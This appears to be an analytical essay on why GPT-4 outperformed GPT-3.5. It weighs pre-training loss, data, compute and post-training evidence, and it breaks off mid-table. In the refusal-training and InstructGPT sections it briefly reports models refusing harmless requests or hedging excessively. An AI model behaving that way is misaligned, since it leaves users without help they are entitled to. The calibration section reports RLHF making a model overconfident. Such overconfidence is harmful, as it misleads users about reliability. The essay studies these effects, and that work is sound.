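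The measure is log-perplexity, which is the pre-training loss averaged over the tokens of a text, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If it falls by 0.022, the model typically gives the right token about 2% more probability than before.

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast.

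These rates describe a line fitted through many models, so they don't give the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the scores were nearly flat after GPT-4, a good part of the early decline probably came from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5, which did better than neighbouring models, would account for some of the rest.

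Several people have questioned the measure, though some of their objections matter less for this pair of models. One concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them raises the average loss even if the model is just as good. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so this problem should not affect the comparison between them.

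However, the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. It also consists only of code, and a model can get better at predicting code simply because its training data included more of it. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that can still improve pre-training. Raschka would also have liked a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would help show whether GPT-4 improved because of scale or something else in its pre-training.

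Pachocki had suggested that AI companies use pre-training loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance. The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that pre-training loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objects that it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows.

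Models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, the last two of which were trained to reason at length before answering. All three have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

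In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress doesn't show up in loss, using open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good base models, scores on the capabilities index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

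Kaplan's objection is weaker for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for o1 and o3. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was a reasoning model, and the only post-training budget OpenAI published from that period, for InstructGPT, was under 2% of the pre-training budget. The objection doesn't apply to GPT-4's seven benchmark scores, because OpenAI ran those tests on the base model. But it does mean we can't use the two base models' losses to predict how much better one chatbot should be than the other.

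### More compute or better data

GPT-4's pre-training may have improved because OpenAI used more compute, better data, or both. The best evidence for telling these apart comes from experiments on much smaller models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two main ways of getting more from the same compute, which are better training recipes and better training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections come from much larger scrapes of the web and were made with more sophisticated filters. One of these filters is a classifier that predicts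 which pages will improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model's loss on a text depends partly on how closely that text resembles its training data.

Better data mattered more than model improvements. At the largest compute budget, $10^{19}$ FLOP, the data improvements raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the model improvements raised it 3.7-fold. A model trained on the 2025 data could therefore match one trained on the 2019 data with about a twelfth of the compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

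There are good reasons to doubt that better data also explains most of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 used roughly two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models. Every bad page in the training data displaces something useful in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times, which works less well than training on more text of lower average quality.

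They also think their 3.7-fold figure understates model improvements. Much of that research aimed to make very large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at a small, fixed budget can't measure that benefit, which may have been important for GPT-4, given that OpenAI had rebuilt its training software beforehand.

Timing is another reason for doubt. Patel and Han's gains built up over six years, but OpenAI finished the GPT-3.5 run in early 2022 and GPT-4's pre-training that August. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement in efficiency, or about 1.9-fold a year if progress was steady. Even a full year of progress in recipes and data between the two models would therefore equal only about a doubling of compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that compute itself increased eightfold.

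On those numbers, scale contributed more than data and model improvements combined. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that OpenAI's private data improved about as fast as the public collections. The private data may have improved much more than that in a single step, if OpenAI licensed text that GPT-3.5 was not trained on or chose material for particular skills, as it did with the maths problems.

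## What did human feedback change in GPT-4?

Human feedback barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. When OpenAI gave the same questions to the model before and after RLHF, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Human feedback made the model much easier to use and better at refusing harmful requests, but it also made the model's probabilities less reliable.

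### The exam comparison

The test covered 28 exams or parts of exams. OpenAI laid out each prompt as an answer key, with several solved problems before the new question. Each solved problem had an explanation and then the letter of the right answer, so the model also wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI sampled the explanations with a little randomness, so a second run could have given somewhat different scores.

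The table shows the four largest rises and the four largest falls. OpenAI published percentages, and the counts follow from the number of questions.

| Exam section | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 35 right (58.3%) | 43 right (71.7%) |
| AMC 12 (school maths contest) | 25 | 5 (20.0%) | 8 (32.0%) |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 31 (51.7%) | 38 (63.3%) |
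| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 27 (67.5%) |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 25 (83.3%) | 23 (76.7%) |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 40 (90.9%) | 37 (84.1%) |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 (66.7%) | 26 (57.8%) |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 27 (90.0%) | 23 (76.7%) |

Across all 28 exams, RLHF raised 13 scores and lowered 15, and scores moved by an average of 5.5 points, up or down. Most of these exams are too short to show that human feedback improved GPT-4's chemistry or damaged its economics.

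Take AP Microeconomics, which has the largest fall after rounding to whole questions. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.900 \times 0.100}{30} + \frac{0.767 \times 0.233}{30}} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5 percentage points. The fall of 13.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time.

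Both models answered the same 30 questions, so it is better to compare them only on the questions where one was right and the other wrong. In the worst case for RLHF, there were only four such questions and the RLHF model got all of them wrong. If each question was equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. With 28 exams, we should expect a few results like this even if RLHF had no effect.

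Differences between test runs could also explain the fall. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI gives the finished GPT-4 a score of 90.0% on the same microeconomics questions, matching the base model. That run probably included the exam's images, while the 76.7% run probably didn't, since other scores in the RLHF column match OpenAI's text-only results. OpenAI doesn't say whether the base model received images. Scores varied between runs even without images. The finished GPT-4 got 69.1% on AP English Literature in one table and 72.7% in another, a difference of two questions.

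The average change is more reliable than the change on any single exam. The 28 changes have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 1.3, and the average effect of RLHF is probably between a loss of two points and a gain of three. Pooling all 3,338 questions gives a similar result, with the RLHF model getting about seven fewer right than the base model. It got 34 fewer right on MKSAP, a long self-assessment test for doctors, and 27 more right on everything else.

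### Does exam ability come from pre-training?

Adding GPT-3.5 to the comparison strengthens the case for OpenAI's view that exam ability comes mainly from pre-training. OpenAI scored five of the exams by the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so all three models' results are on the same scale.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 base model | GPT-4 after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory Sommelier | 80% | 90.5% | 92.2% |
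| Certified Sommelier | 58% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Advanced Sommelier | 46% | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| MKSAP | 53% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 40% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Average | 55.4% | 75.6% | 78.7% |

On these exams, the GPT-4 base model scored an average of 20 points higher than GPT-3.5, and the finished GPT-4 scored 23 points higher. About 87% of the gap therefore existed before GPT-4 received any human feedback. GPT-3.5 had already been post-trained, since it was a version of ChatGPT, but the GPT-4 base model had not.

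This is good evidence about knowledge and reasoning on multiple-choice questions. It's weaker evidence about quality in general, partly because the solved problems in the prompt replaced much of what post-training does, removing one of the main advantages the RLHF model would have had in everyday use.

OpenAI also left out the essays and other free-response questions. It had asked them as plain instructions, which would have favoured the model trained to follow instructions, and it acknowledged that a fair comparison was difficult. The test therefore omits long written answers, which are a large part of what people use a chatbot for and where human feedback seems most likely to matter.

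A third problem is that OpenAI worked to keep the average flat. It wrote in its launch post that RLHF lowers exam performance "without active effort", so a more careless version of RLHF would have scored lower than 74.0%. OpenAI didn't describe the effort, but it may have mixed in ordinary next-token training, as it had for InstructGPT.

Other developers' models show that post-training can either raise or lower test scores. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on specialist knowledge and found that the base versions generally did better. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 lost the most. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a stage of instruction tuning on code that raised the model's HumanEval score from 57.3 to 70.7. Post-training can raise a test score when the developer aims it at the skill being tested.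 OpenAI did no specific training for the exams, so its result doesn't show how much post-training aimed at them could have added.

### The base model in conversation

Post-training made a much larger difference to GPT-4's performance in conversation. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the GPT-4 base model, which they accessed through an OpenAI research programme, on MT-Bench, LMSYS's set of two-part questions. Instead of training the model, they prompted it with rules for a good assistant and three sample exchanges.

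With this help, the GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first questions and 5.04 on the follow-ups, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. GPT-3.5 had scored 8.08 and 7.81 in LMSYS's tests, so the base model was about level with it on the first questions and far behind on the follow-ups. The base model was 20 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on exams but no better as a chatbot, at least with only three examples to go on.

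The prompt explains some of the poor follow-up score, because none of its three examples contained a second question. When Zhao and colleagues added two-part examples for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The same change raised Mistral-7B's score only from 5.55 to 5.68, and they didn't report a GPT-4 score with these examples. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap, but adding more examples to other models' prompts didn't close it.

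Post-training raised GPT-4's score by about 2.5 points on average, more than twice its lead over GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained, so this gain doesn't show that post-training caused the lead.

Janus, a LessWrong user who tried the base model directly, also found it capable but awkward. In the forum discussion *Impressions from base GPT-4*, janus compared it with code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model. Janus thought GPT-4 was "unambiguously qualitatively much more intelligent" and made far more sense on technical subjects. It was also more sensitive to the prompt than earlier base models. Small inconsistencies in a prompt could send the text off course or make it stop.

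These are the impressions of one enthusiast, janus, who typically generated four continuations at a time and chose among them. Still, this is one of the few first-hand comparisons of the two base models, and it fits the exam results: GPT-4's base model had the ability, but drawing it out took skill and patience.

### Teaching GPT-4 what to refuse

Post-training clearly changed how GPT-4 handled harmful requests. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed the company's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

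After ordinary RLHF, the model still sometimes gave dangerous advice, refused harmless requests or hedged too much. OpenAI blamed this partly on incomplete instructions to the people ranking the answers. Its main remedy was to add rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. One published rubric also distinguishes refusals that give reasons from those that don't, so OpenAI can reward a particular style of refusal.

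This extra reward is added to the score from the ordinary reward model, which may rate a detailed answer to a harmful question above a refusal. Suppose the reward model gives the answer 3 points and the refusal 1. The rule-based reward must then give the refusal over 2 points more than the answer for the refusal to score higher overall. OpenAI adjusted the weights to overcome such gaps and rewrote some of the conflicting training data. It also added examples of good refusals to the instruction tuning, because reinforcement learning can only reward a style of refusal if the model sometimes produces it.

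OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to be less likely to refuse requests because of a few alarming words. It had its models rewrite forbidden requests into acceptable ones that were as similar as possible, then checked that GPT-4 answered them. In one of OpenAI's published examples, an early GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and then suggested places such as duty-free shops.

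OpenAI similarly used GPT-4 to reduce made-up claims in tasks such as summarising a document. GPT-4 listed the unsupported claims in a response and rewrote the response without them, repeating this up to five times. If it then found no more errors, OpenAI added both versions to the reward model's training data, with the corrected one marked as better. On internal tests of this kind of error, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

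The comparisons with GPT-3.5 don't isolate the effect of post-training, since GPT-4 also had a different base model. For instance, OpenAI removed some erotic text from GPT-4's pre-training data, which may have lowered the toxicity figure. Differences between versions of GPT-4 are stronger evidence of the effect of post-training. When OpenAI's testers asked how to make a bomb, an early version gave an overview of possible steps and a later one refused.

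### Calibration

Post-training also made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU by grouping answer options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plotting how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was nearly perfect, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.007. Post-training raised the error to 0.074.

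The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on the available evidence the first is right 70% of the time. If a model gives the first answer probability $p$, its average pre-training loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 0.93 at $p = 0.95$, so it penalizes overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that if a base model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities, training should already have made that improvement.

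Now suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, when the model always gives the likelier answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) gives the same explanation, that reinforcement learning moves probability towards the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

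Reward models can make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these models often favour confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks don't help either, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

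Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration, though. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that one model's calibration error on trivia questions fell from 0.146 to 0.12 after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Another model's error rose by 0.042 after reinforcement learning alone.

GPT-4's loss of calibration does not mean it lost knowledge. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 could usually express better-calibrated confidence in words than in their token probabilities, particularly if they first listed several possible answers. OpenAI's plots also cover only multiple-choice questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that calibration in free writing is different, and argues that post-training can reduce false statements while making calibration worse.

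### The unicorn drawings

Some users suspected that safety training had made GPT-4 less capable. The best-known example comes from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who tested early versions of the model for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They repeatedly asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. The drawings improved over several months of development, but when Bubeck presented the work, he said they got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety.

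This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that RLHF lowers exam scores unless the developer works to prevent it. But the evidence is a single prompt, judged by eye, and OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. Drawing a unicorn is also an unusual skill that OpenAI had little reason to protect, so it could have got worse while the exam average stayed flat.

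## Can post-training make people prefer a smaller model?

Post-training can make people prefer a much smaller model, at least when the larger one has had none. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the strongest evidence that post-training could explain GPT-4's lead, but GPT-3.5 was already post-trained, so the result doesn't apply directly to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

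### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI applied instruction tuning and RLHF to GPT-3 models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the outputs of all three.

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. In a sample of such prompts, about 46% asked the model to write something, such as a story, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning alone, and also compared some models directly with each other.

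| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after instruction tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after tuning on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

All the opponents have 175 billion parameters. The margins of error are two to four points, so the order of the last four rows means little.

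Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prompt for GPT-3, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. This prompt cut InstructGPT's Elo lead from about 301 points to about 156. Nearly half of the original lead therefore came from GPT-3 lacking cues about what people wanted, which a good prompt could supply. Labelers still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3.

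The FLAN and T0 results show that the choice of examples matters more than the number. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, and both models did slightly worse than the one it had instruction-tuned on about 13,000 prompts. Public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and short questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

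The labelers may have preferred InstructGPT only because it was trained to match their tastes. OpenAI therefore hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same contracting companies, so they may have had similar tastes. The original prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, so OpenAI tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

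The preference reflected more than tone. When customers asked for a summary or an answer based on a supplied text, InstructGPT models added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often. But they hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that this habit came from their instructions to labelers to reward humility.

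### The benchmark scores went the other way

People preferred the small InstructGPT even though it was much worse than GPT-3 on standard benchmarks. The table gives few-shot scores, so GPT-3's prompts included examples of how to do each task.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 175B | 175B after RLHF | 175B after RLHF with pre-training text mixed in | 1.3B after RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
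| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

"B" stands for billions of parameters. OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for the models in the last two columns.

Plain RLHF lowered all four of the large model's scores. Mixing in eight pieces of pre-training text for every answer the model generated recovered about three-quarters of the lost points on DROP and translation, and all of them on the other two tests. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt, where the large InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

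OpenAI also tried a simpler fix, raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a hundredfold increase did not restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers. Keeping the old abilities seems to require some continued training on the old data.

The last column matters most for the argument about GPT-4. The small InstructGPT scored 23 points lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and 12 points lower on translation, but labelers still preferred its answers. Better post-training can therefore make people prefer a less capable model. It would be a natural explanation if GPT-4 had led GPT-3.5 only in preference ratings, but GPT-4 also has a large lead on benchmarks, which needs another explanation.

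### What it cost

Instruction tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and reinforcement learning took another 60. Together they used about 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days it took to pre-train GPT-3.

The small model was also very cheap to pre-train. It has 1.3 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 models each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the $6ND$ rule gives

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

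or about 27 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of GPT-3's pre-training.

Ouyang and colleagues partly answer Türkoğlu's objection about the cost of labels. They write that collecting the data and doing all the training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they don't give a dollar amount.

### The GPT-3.5 series

InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, but OpenAI later released several models in the GPT-3.5 series with different post-training. Comparing them is a rough way to separate the effect of a new base model from that of new post-training.

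Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, traced the series from OpenAI's documentation:

| Model | Built on | Further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | An undocumented descendant of GPT-3 | Text and a large amount of computer code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning |
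| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Tuning for chat |

The supervised tuning used answers written by people, plus answers from OpenAI's models that labelers had rated seven out of seven. OpenAI called this method FeedME.

Ye and colleagues tested the models on 21 datasets, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows four of them. In ACE 2005 and CoNLL 2003, the model has to find names of people, places and organisations in a text, and in the laptop test, it has to judge whether a reviewer liked a particular feature. The laptop scores are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are F1 scores.

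| Test | Examples | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 1.1 (reading) | 0 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 54.9 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (reading) | 3 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| ACE 2005 (names) | 0 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 37.0 | 34.7 |
| ACE 2005 (names) | 3 | 26.5 | 65.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
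| CoNLL 2003 (names) | 0 | 18.8 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| CoNLL 2003 (names) | 3 | 35.5 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 57.7 |
| Laptop reviews | 0 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| Laptop reviews | 3 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

The most useful comparison is between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI listed the same tuning method for both but used a newer base model for text-davinci-002. Comparing them is therefore close to changing the base model while keeping the tuning method the same, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4. Text-davinci-002 scored higher in seven of the eight rows, by as much as 36 points.

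Changing the post-training had less consistent effects. Supervised tuning of code-davinci-002 raised its ACE 2005 score when the prompt had no examples but nearly halved it when the prompt had three. Reinforcement learning then recovered part of that loss. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an essay on the origins of GPT-3.5, describes the same pattern. It suggests that tuning made the models better at following requests without examples but worse at learning from examples, and that mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning may have restored some of that ability. The CoNLL 2003 results don't fit this account, because tuning lowered the score without examples and raised it with them.

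Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. They conclude that RLHF makes responses more human-like without directly improving performance on language tasks. OpenAI seems to have had a similar view of the two models. Its documentation, as copied in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes text-davinci-002 as having "similar capabilities" to text-davinci-003 but being trained with supervised learning.

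The scoring method causes some of the apparent losses. Correct answers on the reading test are short phrases, but gpt-3.5-turbo tends to answer in full sentences. Without examples, 27% of its answers matched the correct phrase exactly, compared with 77% for code-davinci-002. With three examples, it answered more briefly, and its F1 score rose from 54.9 to 79.9. A person using ChatGPT might well prefer the full sentence.

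The results are also noisy. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 questions per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the other two models on the full sets. With 100 questions, a model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Changing the wording of the prompt also typically moved text-davinci-002's score on SQuAD by about 11 points when the prompt included no examples. Sampling error can't explain the 29-point drop on ACE 2005, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

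### Were the base models really the same?

These comparisons depend on which models were built from which, and that is partly uncertain. OpenAI didn't document how it got from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* argues that they probably had different base models. Code-davinci-002's training data ran to 2021, about two years later than GPT-3's. It could also process 8,192 tokens at once instead of 2,048, and that capacity is hard to add to a model of this type after it has been trained.

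According to the same essay, code-davinci-002 had probably already gone through some instruction tuning. If so, it was not a true base model, and comparing it with text-davinci-002 understates the effect of tuning.

It's also doubtful that gpt-3.5-turbo shared a base model with the others. OpenAI listed a later data cutoff for it. Ye and colleagues suspected that it was smaller and that this explained some of its lower scores. A smaller size would fit its low price and later estimates of its size. OpenAI also warned that even models with the same listed training method may have had different data, so the jump from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 may partly reflect better tuning data.

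Outsiders can no longer repeat the tests with better samples. OpenAI announced in *gpt 4 api general availability* that it would replace text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with a newer model in January 2024.

### Does the InstructGPT result apply to GPT-4?

GPT-3.5 already had post-training, so InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the instruction-tuned model of the same size is a fairer parallel than the comparison with GPT-3. Labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT, which had more post-training than the instruction-tuned model. GPT-4's win rate over GPT-3.5 was 70%, so better post-training alone can produce a gap of about that size. I would not put much weight on how closely the two win rates match, though.

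The match is suggestive at best, because InstructGPT's advantage came from adding reinforcement learning for the first time, and GPT-3.5 had already been trained with it. For post-training to explain GPT-4's advantage, OpenAI would have needed an equally large gain from refining a method it was already using.

Among InstructGPT models, which had the same post-training, labelers rated larger models higher. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can outweigh a large difference in size, but not that size stops mattering when both models are well trained.

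### Small open models that matched GPT-4

By 2024, people were rating some small post-trained models as highly as the original GPT-4. This comparison is a better test than InstructGPT because every model in it had been tuned for chat. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemma 2, a family of models with downloadable weights, gives Chatbot Arena scores for Google's and OpenAI's models. The compute figures for Gemma 2 below come from the $6ND$ rule.

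| Model | Approximate pre-training compute | Arena score | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 1116 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 1186 | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 1187 | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 1218 | 75.2% |

The Arena score for GPT-3.5 is for the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, which may have been smaller than the model in the compute estimate. The MMLU scores for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are for the base models.

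A model doesn't need GPT-4's scale to earn a high preference rating. Arena voters rated the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 level with GPT-4, although its own pre-training used about a fiftieth as much compute. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 used roughly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.5, and its 32-point lead over GPT-4 in Arena rating implies a win rate of about 55%.

On MMLU, a test of knowledge, however, the 27-billion-parameter model closed only about a third of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 9-billion-parameter model closed less than a tenth. As with InstructGPT, people's preferences did not match benchmark scores, perhaps partly because voters also respond to style and length.

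Post-training explains only part of these ratings. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. Google also had two more years of experience filtering training text than OpenAI had when it trained GPT-4.

The 9-billion-parameter model also learned from a larger one through distillation. In ordinary pre-training, a model sees only the token that actually came next. If a sentence reads "she poured a cup of tea", the model gets no credit for thinking "coffee" was nearly as likely. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model supplies a probability for every possible token, and the smaller "student" learns to match them. At each position $t$, the student minimises

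$$-\sum_{v} P_T(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \, \log P_S(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Google tested the benefit by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without a teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 67.7 with distillation and 60.3 without. The compute figure for the 9-billion-parameter model leaves out the cost of training and running its teacher.

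Google pre-trained the 27-billion-parameter model without distillation, so distillation at that stage can't explain its rating. But a larger model generated most of the example answers used for instruction-tuning the whole family, and the reward model was about ten times the size of the model it scored. The small models therefore got some of the benefit of scale through post-training. Google also used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chatbot conversations, so the models were trained on the kinds of request that Arena visitors make. OpenAI had done much the same for InstructGPT with its customers' prompts.

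## Can post-training supply abilities the base model lacks?

Post-training can supply abilities the base model lacks, but usually only when the training data include examples of them, such as worked solutions from a stronger model. The general-purpose tuning of 2022 and 2023 seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, because researchers can test those before and after post-training.

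### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were almost as good as ChatGPT. If they were right, cheap post-training on a weaker base model was enough to reproduce GPT-3.5's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

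Imitation training barely changed benchmark scores. The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
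| --- | --- | --- |
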